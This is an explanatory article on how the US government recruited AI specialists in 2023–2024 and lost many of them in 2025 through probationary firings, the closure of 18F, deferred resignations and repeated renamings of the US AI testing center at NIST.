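# Turnover of Government AI Staff and the Loss of Institutional Expertise

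## Government AI bodies and how their staff are employed

Since 2023 several governments have hired specialists in artificial intelligence (AI). Some test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, and others build or buy AI systems for public services such as benefits and health care. Britain and the United States announced the first dedicated testing bodies within days of each other in November 2023. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the order behind much of the US recruitment, and within weeks he began to shrink the federal workforce. Many of the new US specialists left that year.

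Losing staff does more harm in government AI work than in most other fields, because agencies have few people with the skills, private employers pay better, and much of the work is too new to have written guidance. How easily a government loses these people depends first on where they work and on what terms.

### Testing models and running public services

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Government testers try to find out how people could misuse such a model, for example whether it can help a novice produce a pathogen or can itself find and exploit software flaws. In pre-deployment testing, they do this before the company releases the model. Companies own the models, so testers need them to grant access. In the United States, companies do so through voluntary memoranda called testing agreements.

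The US government body that tests AI systems is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Here, "US testing center" refers to the body under all three names. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign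 systems, including for possible hidden backdoors.

The center that does all this is very small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

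Far more of the American government works on building and buying AI for public services. Two units, neither of which began as an AI office, supplied much of the general technical talent. The US Digital Service, founded in 2014 after the failed launch of the health insurance site HealthCare.gov, sent engineers and designers from the White House into agencies to repair and build digital services. 18F, founded the same year in the General Services Administration, did similar work for agencies that paid for its time. In early 2025, Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, which he used for his cost-cutting drive, and the General Services Administration closed 18F.

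Agencies also have their own AI offices, usually under a chief AI officer, to oversee their uses of AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, five times the 2023 total, and five large agencies accounted for over half. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 uses in health and medical services, and the Justice Department listed 170 in law enforcement. Many of the people in these offices supervise vendors more than they write code, since contractors were involved in 72% of fully deployed systems for which agencies disclosed an origin.

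Staff in the two workforces cannot easily do each other's jobs. An evaluator at the testing center knows how to draw out a model's hidden abilities and whom to call at a handful of companies. An engineer at Veterans Affairs knows one set of medical records, the rules that govern it and the supplier's contract for maintaining the software.

Several White House offices sit above the agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the rules for agencies' own use of AI, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on technology. The White House also became more involved in model testing during 2026. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the testing center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*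 (2026), which cites the news site The Information. In October Trump made his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the administration's "AI czar". He also announced a new coordinating body, described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered both AI testing and the government's own use of AI for fifteen months. The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults (Federal Register, 2023). It also told the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether a model could generate nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to make developers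 of the most powerful models report their training plans, security measures and red-team results. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For the government's own use of AI, the order set up a council under OMB, provided for chief AI officers, and launched the AI talent surge, a drive to hire specialists across agencies.

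Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. In a second order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The repeal also ended the reporting duty, so the testers depended on the companies' consent. Much of the rest survived, and Brookings found that OMB's later memoranda kept the chief AI officers, the procurement reforms and the public inventories of AI uses.

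The revocation did not by itself abolish the testing center or end anyone's job. Biden's order never mentioned a safety institute; his administration announced one separately, two days after he signed the order. The order gave agencies a reason to hire people, but they made each appointment under civil service law.

### Forms of federal employment

US civil service law sorts staff into overlapping categories, and the differences between them matter most when an employee is removed. The table gives the rules as of January 2025.

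| Form | Who holds it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | An official whom the sitting administration chooses | At the administration's wish, at any time; normally at a change of president |
| Career civil servant | An official who won the post on merit and serves successive administrations | After probation, only for misconduct, poor performance or similar cause, with notice and a right of appeal, or through a formal layoff |
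| Excepted service | Staff whom an agency hires outside the standard competition, often for scarce skills | Varies by post; most gain a right of appeal after two years, eligible veterans after one |
| Term appointment | Someone in a post with a fixed end date, usually within four years | Lapses on its date; the agency needs no reason not to renew |
| Probationary employee | A worker in the first year or two of a post | On short written notice, with an appeal only on narrow grounds such as partisan discrimination |
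| Detailee | An employee on loan from another agency | Either agency can end the loan; the employee returns to the home post |

One person can fit several rows. For example, a machine-learning engineer might hold a term appointment in the excepted service and still be in the trial period, and would then have very little job security.

To remove a career civil servant for cause, an agency ordinarily has to give 30 days' written notice with reasons, hear the employee's answer and issue a written decision. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal workers. An agency can dismiss a probationary employee with little more than a letter. Schedule Policy/Career, a job category the second Trump administration introduced in 2025, removes the stronger protections from career staff whose work the government classes as influencing policy.

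Even employees with full protection can lose their jobs if the agency abolishes their positions. In a formal layoff, which federal rules call a reduction in force, the agency ranks the affected staff by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance. New employees and people on fixed terms generally rank low.

Most recruits of the AI talent surge were newcomers. Brookings notes that probation can last up to three years in some agencies, and that at least a quarter of the AI-specific federal job listings it counted from 2016 onward were posted in 2024 or later. Anyone who took such a job in 2024 was likely to be on probation when the administration changed. Brookings considers it unclear how many lost their jobs simply because they were the easiest to remove.

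Fixed terms also produce turnover under any president. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, the Digital Corps and the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration created to bring people in for two years, let specialists work in government without spending a whole career there, but their terms have a set end. Brookings regards such programs as useful but argues that they work well only alongside permanent staff, who can make use of the temporary staff's skills and continue their work after they leave. That seems right. Because fixed-term staff are expected to leave, a count of departures is hard to interpret without knowing how many were already due.

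### Turnover, change of mission and loss of technical memory

When power changes hands, a government body may lose staff, get a different job to do, or lose technical memory, which is what an organization can still do and explain after staff leave. Technical memory is held in people, records, code, data and working relationships. Public argument tends to confuse these three changes, but any one can happen without the other two.

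The US testing center changed directors repeatedly in 2026, while its published tasks changed little. ABC News reported that the administration hired and fired one director within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. People can also leave a unit but stay in government. According to Reuters, the administration was planning in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

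The autumn 2026 renaming is weak evidence of a new mission, because it was part of a general change in official vocabulary. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump issued an order on 29 September replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official language. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, but the order gives SI the existing statutory definition of AI. The law firm Wiley notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on the State and Energy Departments' web pages.

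The center's task list supports this. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* and SSTI both reproduce parts of the June 2025 list. The corresponding tasks in the current list are nearly the same, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces a specific reference to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The 2025 renaming went further, though how much further is debatable. An early draft of the announcement left the body's responsibilities largely the same, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), although the name it reported was not the final one. Slides by NIST (2025) confirm that the center stayed inside NIST, and it continued to evaluate models, but its stance toward other countries changed. Under Biden, the institute had helped found an international network of AI safety institutes.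 The new task list in ETCentric included a duty to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The mission therefore changed in part without anyone having to resign. Task lists record what leaders announce, however, and the daily work may differ.

Technical memory is the hardest of the three to observe. Suppose an evaluator leaves after reporting that a model scored 40% on a test of hacking skill. A successor who wants to repeat the test on next year's model needs the exact questions, the scoring code, the version of the model tested and the team's reasons for throwing out certain runs. The center keeps most of its technical memory if the evaluator left all of this in order, but otherwise nobody can reproduce the score.

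Institutional memory can fail even when no staff leave. Some agencies don't assign permanent identifiers to their AI uses, and OMB's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 omit the identifiers that exist. Brookings therefore had to match entries by agency and name, and could track only a little over 1,000 uses from 2024 to 2025.

Publication is one safeguard, because a public report remains available after its authors leave. In November 2026, ABC News reported that the testing center had stopped publishing its research. Just over two weeks later, the center's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) was opened for public comment, so at least some of its methods were reaching the public again. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains by using an AI system.

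### Names and dates

These are the US testing center's names, with the changes of governing party in Washington and London, from 2023 to December 2026.

- **1 November 2023:** the Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), inside NIST.
- **5 July 2024:** in Britain, a Labour government replaces the Conservatives.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump succeeds Biden and revokes Executive Order 14110. The center keeps its name for four more months.
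- **3 June 2025:** Lutnick announces the change to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a date that follows from ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
- **29 September 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14434, on the term "Super Intelligence".
- **By 12 October 2026:** the center is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name Reuters used that day and the one it still has in December.

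## How the United States hired AI specialists in 2023 and 2024

In the year after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, federal agencies hired just over 250 people for AI work. The government could not match industry pay, so Biden's officials shortened the hiring process, asked existing technology fellowships to recruit for AI, and appealed to candidates' sense of public service.

### The order's hiring deadlines

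Section 10.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, set deadlines counted from 30 October 2023. Within 45 days, White House officials had to decide which missions most needed AI staff and convene a task force to speed up and track hiring. Within 60 days, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had to review whether agencies needed a faster way to fill AI jobs and consider allowing temporary appointments. Within 90 days, OPM had to organize a pooled hiring action, in which several agencies recruit from one list of qualified candidates. Guidance on pay was due within 120 days.

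Officials largely kept to this timetable. The task force first met on 17 November, and OPM issued its memorandum on faster hiring on 29 December, the sixtieth day. For the pooled action, ten specialists from nine agencies worked out what skills a government data scientist needed, and OPM advertised the job in January 2024. These details come from *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO examined 13 requirements on AI management and staffing and rated all of them fully implemented. But it checked whether agencies had set up the councils and issued the plans and memoranda that Biden had asked for, so an agency could pass without hiring anyone.

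The hiring surge also extended beyond engineers. According to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), agencies were recruiting for "AI and AI-enabling" roles. The AI-enabling roles included privacy lawyers, economists, product managers and recruiters, so none of the official totals should be read as a count of engineers alone.

### Direct hire and temporary appointments

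In an ordinary federal competition, an agency scores and ranks the applicants, gives veterans preference, and traditionally chooses from the top three. Direct hire removes these steps, according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, but the agency must still advertise the vacancy on the government's jobs website. The December 2023 memorandum allowed direct hire for IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers and program analysts working on AI, from the middle grades of the federal pay scale to the top. The permission runs until the end of 2028 unless OPM withdraws it.

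The same memorandum let agencies make temporary appointments in the excepted service. An agency could adjust the qualifications for a post, fill it quickly and keep the person for up to four years, if the work helped carry out the executive order.

Most AI job advertisements still used the ordinary hiring process. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force found that about 30% of advertisements for AI and AI-enabling jobs used direct hire in the months after the order. Brookings later found that nearly 33% of AI postings used expedited hiring, compared with 17% for other technical jobs. The share of recruits hired in these ways may have been higher, because one advertisement can fill dozens of posts.

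### The units that recruited

Three fellowship-style programs recruited technologists and either placed them in agencies or sent them to help agencies. Agencies also hired directly. The table uses the task force's figures from April 2024, and those for direct hiring are based on agencies' own reports.

| Route | Whom it hired | AI and AI-enabling hires, 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 |
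|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | Senior technologists, for "tours of duty" | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Senior technologists, for one year as advisers inside agencies | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | People early in their careers, for two years leading to a permanent job | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies directly | All levels | More than 150 | No figure |

The programs attracted many applicants. The Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps together received over 2,500 applications for AI roles in the two weeks after Biden signed the order. The US Digital Service drew 3,109 new applicants, of whom 507 had relevant AI expertise. The task force reported that applications to the Digital Service had risen by 2,325%, probably largely because so few AI specialists had applied before. Interest continued into October 2024, when over 2,000 people registered for an online job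 fair and about 3,400 more joined a waiting list, according to OPM (2024).

Hiring applicants took much longer than attracting them. In February 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Corps, a team modeled on the US Digital Service, and planned to fill 50 posts through direct hire. Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, told a House committee that June that more than 6,000 people had applied, seven had started work and another 19 were going through the entry process (*Testimony of Eric Hysen*, 2024). By the end of October the corps had just over 30 members, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). FedScoop reported that they included people from Google and PricewaterhouseCoopers, but also from the US Digital Service, the Naval Observatory and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Some recruits were therefore current or former federal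 employees, and hiring them added less to the government's total expertise than the number of recruits suggests.

Direct hire speeds up the selection of candidates, but it doesn't remove the checks that follow. Hysen said security clearances sometimes determined how fast the department could bring in cybersecurity staff. The department's separate Cybersecurity Service had received nearly 25,000 applications since November 2021 and had put 189 people to work by May 2024.

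### US AISI's first team

Recruiting was harder for US AISI than for most agencies because very few people had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and most of them worked for AI companies or small nonprofits. Its first leaders came from government. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became director in February 2024, and Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on AI risk, became chief technology officer.

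In April, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named several more senior staff, including specialists from outside government. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety. He had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as their developers intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose staff did some of the earliest outside testing of frontier models. Adam Russell, of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, became chief vision officer, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, became senior adviser.

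This small group worked quickly. In July 2024 US AISI released draft guidelines for developers on managing the misuse of their models, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). By the end of October it had signed testing agreements with two leading developers and begun pre-deployment testing, according to the White House. That month, when US AISI was less than a year old, Biden also issued a national security memorandum that made it the center of the whole government's testing of advanced models.

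### Pay

In 2024 the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, had a maximum salary of $191,900 a year. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force conceded that for technical roles the "government cannot match private sector compensation". *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the first Trump administration, had already complained that private laboratories were luring experts away with much higher wages.

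According to GAO, OPM's pay guidance of February 2024 described payments that agencies could already make: bonuses for joining, relocating or staying, help with student loans, higher starting salaries for unusually qualified people, and special pay rates for critical posts. OPM also drafted a bill to raise the limits on several of these, and the task force asked Congress to pass it. Biden's 2025 budget proposal asked Congress for $20 million for AI and technology staff at the US Digital Service and $8 million for hiring at eleven agencies' digital teams.

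Recruiters talked mostly about the work. Mina Hsiang, who ran the US Digital Service, noted industry's "massive pay packages" but told prospective applicants that "the problem and the impact should be deeply motivating" (Fortune, 2024). Biden officials hired Angelica Quirarte in early 2024 to recruit technologists. She told Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that engineers liked the chance to use huge data sets to improve services for millions of people.

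Some evidence indicates that lower pay need not lead to high turnover. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity Service, which has its own market-sensitive pay system, kept 94% of its staff for two years, compared with an average of 80% in the technology industry, according to Hysen. He cautioned that the program was still new. Its staff also differ from AI researchers, whom companies were competing for more fiercely in 2024. But the figure suggests that the pay gap limited whom the government could recruit more than how long recruits stayed.

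Recruits who joined for the mission accepted lower pay partly in exchange for meaningful and fairly stable work. When jobs stop looking secure, an employer that pays less therefore has more trouble attracting and keeping staff than one that pays more.

### More than 200, or about 250

Bennett reports two totals for the surge. Former officials told him that the administration had persuaded more than 200 AI experts to join the government, while Quirarte said she had helped to hire about 250.

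The government's own reports suggest that the two figures differ mainly because they come from different dates. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force counted at least 172 hires by the end of March 2024. The White House reported a total of more than 200 in late July, covering both national security and other work, and more than 250 three months later. In November, OPM also said that more than 250 AI practitioners had started work in the past year. Quirarte's number matches the autumn count. The former officials' "more than 200" matches the July count, although it is also consistent with the later one.

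Quirarte's figure is most likely the total for the program she worked on. It can't be the number of people she recruited personally, because she arrived in early 2024 and agencies had made well over half of the 250 hires by the end of March. About 250 is the better estimate of the cohort's size when Trump took office, although it may be slightly low, since hiring presumably continued between November and January.

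Both numbers are small compared with what agencies wanted. They planned to hire over 500 more AI and AI-enabling staff by September 2025, and told the AI and Tech Talent Task Force that they would need another 350. The plan excluded the Defense Department, which intended to hire thousands. Daniel Ho, a law professor who studies government use of AI, praised OPM for authorizing direct hire but criticized it for failing to produce an overdue forecast of AI staffing needs and a formal job category for AI work. In comments that Stanford Law School reproduced, he warned that the talent surge could turn into a "talent blip" without them.

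### Whether fast hiring weakened job protection

Many of the recruits later lost their jobs when the Trump administration dismissed probationary and term employees, former officials told Bennett. Direct hire speeds up selection but doesn't make a permanent post less secure. Someone hired this way serves the same probation as someone hired through a full competition, and gains the same protection at the end.

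The 2024 reports group recruits by program and do not break them down by probation, fixed term or excepted service, but their dates and plans allow rough estimates. Everyone in the surge joined after 30 October 2023 and so had spent less than fifteen months in the new post when Trump took office. Any recruit with a two-year trial period, which is common in the excepted service, was still in it. Those with a one-year probation were still in it if they had started after 20 January 2024. About 80 of the 250 recruits arrived after March 2024, and they alone made up nearly a third of the cohort. The full share still in their first year was probably a good deal higher, since some of the earlier 172 must have started in February or March. A few of these people may have completed probation in a previous federal job.

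The AI and Tech Talent Task Force expected the Presidential Innovation Fellows to take on 34 people for AI and AI-enabling work and the Digital Corps to take on 52. If both programs met their plans, about a third of the 250 hires were on fellowships of one or two years. The true share on fixed terms would be higher, because this figure leaves out the temporary excepted appointments and the US Digital Service's tours of duty. The one-year fellows who joined in early 2024 were due to finish in early 2025 whoever won the election, unless their agencies extended their terms.

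Temporary appointments did combine speed with weak protection. Agencies got specialists sooner, but the jobs had end dates and were tied to an executive order that the next president could revoke. Fellowships had a similar drawback, except that the Digital Corps offered a permanent post to those who completed the two years. Direct hire may also have weakened protection slightly, because dropping veterans' preference could have produced a cohort with fewer veterans, who rank higher for retention in a layoff.

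Faster hiring probably made recruits to permanent posts safer from dismissal, because they finished probation sooner. An engineer who applied in November 2023 and started through direct hire in early January 2024 would have completed a one-year probation before Trump's inauguration. An engineer who applied for the same kind of job that month but went through the full competition and started in May would still have had more than three months left.

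## How AI staff left the US government in 2025

AI specialists left during a general reduction that cut the federal civilian workforce by about 10% in a year, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026), which uses OPM data. The Trump administration does not seem to have singled them out. Almost 20,000 of those who left were technology workers of various kinds, according to *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). OPM counts departures by agency and occupation but had no formal job category for AI work, so any figure for AI staff alone comes from people who knew them or from inference.

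### Dismissal of probationary and term staff

On inauguration day OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, told agencies to list all their probationary employees by 24 January and decide promptly whether to keep them. Within weeks OPM was ordering dismissals. The *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reconstructs the process from the government's own emails. On 12 February OPM sent agencies a template dismissal letter and told them to finish by the end of the next day, later extending the deadline to 17 February. Agencies could keep their best performers in "mission-critical" jobs but had to explain their choices to OPM. They dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month.

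Every letter based on the template cited poor performance. OPM told agencies to state a failing even where no earlier review had found one, and Alsup found no evidence of a failing by anyone dismissed under the directive. People kept their jobs if OPM accepted that their work was critical. The Justice Department got an exemption for its 1,273 probationary attorneys, and the National Transportation Safety Board kept all 20 of its probationary employees after its chair explained that 19 of them were investigating recent disasters. A newly hired AI engineer could be exempted in the same way, but only if someone senior argued that the engineer's work was critical.

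Experienced people were also at risk, because a career employee who changes agencies or moves into management may have to serve probation again. Former officials told Bennett that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in its first months, fired hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or held fixed-term appointments.

That "hundreds" is an informal estimate. CBS News' *Court records show how many federal workers were fired and rehired* lists firmer numbers, from declarations that 18 agencies filed in court in March. Homeland Security had dismissed 313 probationary employees, the General Services Administration (GSA) 366, and the Commerce Department 791 out of 9,000. These totals cover every kind of job, so they don't show how many of those dismissed worked on AI. But Commerce dismissed only about 9% of its probationary employees,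 so most of them kept their jobs, at least through this first round.

### What happened at NIST

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people. The cuts would include 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the offices that run the CHIPS program, which subsidizes the semiconductor industry. Axios wrote that the cuts meant US AISI "is gutted". The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the figure at up to roughly 500. It reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not yet decided how many people to cut.

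Later coverage was much less cautious. Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for", and Lawfare described the 497 dismissals as a plan that Trump had announced.

NIST planned to dismiss its probationary employees on Friday 28 February. Alsup issued a first ruling against OPM that week, and although it did not cover the Commerce Department, NIST paused the dismissals, according to Government Executive's *Some agencies are still firing probationers while others have recalled theirs* (2025). The following Monday, NIST dismissed 73 people, about a seventh of the number reportedly planned. Axios (2025) also reported 73 dismissals, citing its own sources, and added that 42 of the 73 worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff.

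Most likely, therefore, none of the 73 were US AISI evaluators. The 31 people from outside the CHIPS offices may have included some of the institute's administrative staff, but neither outlet reported any. In *On the US AI Safety Institute* (Hyperdimensional, 6 March 2025), the policy writer Dean Ball noted that virtually all of the institute's staff were on probation and that firing them would have threatened its existence, but that the threat "did not come to fruition". The court's ruling may have helped, since NIST paused the firings because of it and returned with a much shorter list of people to fire.

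The 73 formally got their jobs back after Judge James Bredar, in Maryland, ordered 18 agencies in mid-March to reinstate their probationary employees. Commerce told him that it had already brought back 27 of its 791 because it needed them and had notified the other 764. Across the 18 agencies, most of those reinstated went on paid leave instead of returning to work.

The reinstatements lasted about three weeks. On 8 April the Supreme Court lifted a separate order by Alsup covering six agencies, and the next day an appeals court allowed dismissals at the agencies under Bredar's order. Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025) explains that both courts doubted the plaintiffs' right to sue and did not decide whether the firings were lawful. Commerce's acting general counsel then wrote to probationers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric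 Administration (NOAA), another Commerce agency, that their dismissals again applied from the original date, according to Douglas and Volcovici. The 73 at NIST probably received the same memo, although the report covers only NOAA.

In September, Alsup ruled on the merits that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their staff and that the dismissals it had directed were unlawful. But he did not order the agencies to reinstate anyone. He wrote that the Supreme Court had made clear it would overrule such an order, and that many people had by then found new jobs or had no post to return to. Instead, he ordered the agencies covered by the ruling to tell each person in writing that the dismissal had not been for personal performance. He also barred them from backdating a second dismissal to the date of the first. The ruling therefore gave an engineer who had moved to a private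 company little more than a corrected personnel file.

According to Zhang, more than 700 people left NIST over the whole year, far more than were dismissed in March, and the agency shrank by 17%. Only about 80 of them took the government's deferred resignation offer, and OPM recorded no completed layoffs there. During the October government shutdown, a second Axios *Scoop* (2025) reported fewer than 40 layoffs at NIST, all in programs for manufacturers and business performance, and a judge temporarily blocked them. The 73 dismissals and about 80 deferred resignations account for less than a quarter of the departures, so the rest must have happened in other ways, such as ordinary resignations, retirements and expired terms.

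Many of those who left in these ways were technical staff. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) quotes figures given in early 2026 by Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. He said the laboratory had lost about 89 people and had 289 left. It therefore lost nearly a quarter of its staff, a larger share than NIST lost as a whole. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the leader of a research group in NIST's computer security division and about ten colleagues left in a single round of departures. The March list, which included no technical staff, therefore badly understates the expertise that NIST lost in 2025.

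### 18F and the US Digital Service

GSA removed 18F's staff through a formal layoff, so even those with full job protection lost their jobs. At about 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 March 2025, Thomas Shedd, who ran GSA's technology services, emailed them that their office was closing. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported about 85 dismissal notices, while Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reported a team of around 90.

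In May, 80 former employees filed a class appeal with the Merit Systems Protection Board, arguing that Musk and DOGE had unlawfully targeted them and that GSA had not followed the layoff requirements (Heckman, 2025, *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE*). If GSA did not follow those requirements, even long-serving employees lost the notice and seniority ranking meant to protect them.

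The AI talent surge did not list 18F among its recruiting programs, but Bennett's sources include 18F's closure among the ways AI experts left, so it must have employed some. Most of the 85 to 90 employees, though, were probably engineers and designers with other specialties. Their projects included helping the tax agency launch Direct File, a free online filing service.

Trump kept the US Digital Service but handed it to DOGE. The service's technologists served "tours of duty", so few had the protections of permanent civil servants. Former officials told Bennett that some AI experts lost their jobs when Musk's team took over the unit, but did not say how many. The number was probably small, since the service had expected to make fewer than ten AI hires under the surge by August 2024.

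Both units also mattered to government AI because their staff knew how to work with agencies. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that the mass firings removed technologists who had spent years reducing agencies' resistance to new systems. Someone who knows how to train a model still needs a colleague who knows which official controls the data and how to persuade that official to cooperate. New recruits would take years to build that knowledge.

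### Deferred and ordinary resignations

The deferred resignation program reached permanent staff whom the government could not easily dismiss. On 28 January 2025 OPM emailed federal workers an offer titled "A Fork in the Road". Those who agreed to resign would keep full pay until 30 September, or until the end of the year if eligible to retire. Some agencies repeated the offer in April. Roughly 154,000 people accepted, about 7% of the federal workforce, according to Eos' *State of the Science Federal Workforce* (2026).

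The program offered months of pay without work, which is worth most to people who can start another job soon, as AI specialists could. Yet take-up varied widely among agencies that employ scientists. Over half of the people who left the Energy Department in 2025 used the program, compared with about one in nine at NIST. OPM's data for 2025 may have missed some late cases, though an update in March 2026 did not much change the overall losses at agencies other than NASA.

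Other people quit. Angelica Quirarte, the recruiter for the talent surge, meant to stay and work on federal hiring under Trump. She had served different administrations in California and considered her job mostly nonpolitical. But she resigned after 23 days, telling Bennett that "you're operating out of fear".

Trump also ordered federal employees back to the office full time and froze hiring, so agencies could seldom replace staff who left. At the science agencies Zhang examined, new recruits in 2025 made up no more than 2% of staff. OPM's figures cover resignations but not the reasons for them, so the number of AI specialists who left over conditions like these is unknown. Some would have returned to better-paid jobs under any president.

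### How many of the surge recruits stayed

In April 2025 Quirarte, a recruiter, estimated that about 10% of her cohort of 250, or around 25 people, were still in the federal government. Bennett's article gives no list or survey to support her estimate.

Quirarte knew the cohort better than almost anyone. But she had left the government by about 12 February, the day OPM circulated its template letter, so she must have learned of most later departures from other people. Recruits who had lost their jobs also had more reason to contact a recruiter than those who had kept them, which would lower her estimate.

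Official data show much lower rates of loss for larger groups. Commerce dismissed about 9% of its probationary employees, NIST shrank by 17% over the whole of 2025, and the federal workforce shrank by about 10%. These figures don't directly test the estimate, because the surge recruits had unusually weak job security and some of their fellowships were ending anyway, so their losses were surely well above average. But the estimate is right only if nine in ten of them left within about three months.

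OPM's figures include length of service, but they can't settle the question. At the Energy Department, for example, the number of physical scientists with less than a year of service fell from 116 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but OPM withheld the length of service of more than 200 others. The hiring freeze would also have reduced the number even if no one had been dismissed, because existing recruits reached a year of service and few new ones arrived.

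A better check comes from the US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship. Its 2024 class had 70 fellows, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis by a legal research institute, and the AI and Tech Talent Task Force had expected 52 recruits that year to do AI or AI-enabling work. By May 2026 the program had taken in no new class under Trump. In July 2026 it graduated its largest class so far, according to *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026). The graduates were almost certainly 2024 recruits who had stayed for the full two years.

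If the Digital Corps met its plan and half of those 52 stayed, they alone would make up Quirarte's 10%. NIST also kept US AISI's evaluators in the March dismissals. So 10% is probably too low for the whole cohort, unless Quirarte meant a narrower group, such as experienced AI engineers. The claim that most of the recruits had gone by April 2025 is more credible, because several former officials told Bennett this independently of Quirarte's percentage, though it is their recollection rather than a count.

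### The administration's case for the cuts

The administration wanted a smaller and cheaper government. GSA told MeriTalk that it had closed 18F in support of Trump's executive orders, including one from 11 February that called for deep cuts to the civilian workforce. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) reports that Shedd's email to staff also cited an instruction to end "non-essential consulting". The label had some basis, since 18F worked as a paid consultancy to other agencies.

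DOGE also promised to modernize federal technology and raise productivity. Brookings criticizes the results but accepts that DOGE identified real problems, including data that agencies could not share, overlapping rules and difficulty recruiting. Some officials may have expected to need fewer technical staff. Sources told Axios in October 2025 that the administration might replace some of the Commerce Department's technical processes with AI, and one industry source expected contractors to take over technical jobs.

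Government lawyers argued that OPM had only given guidance on carrying out the president's policy, and that each agency had chosen which probationary employees to dismiss and could have ignored the template letter. Alsup rejected this because the emails showed agencies pleading with OPM for exemptions. He also found that government counsel had fabricated part of a quotation from one of those emails.

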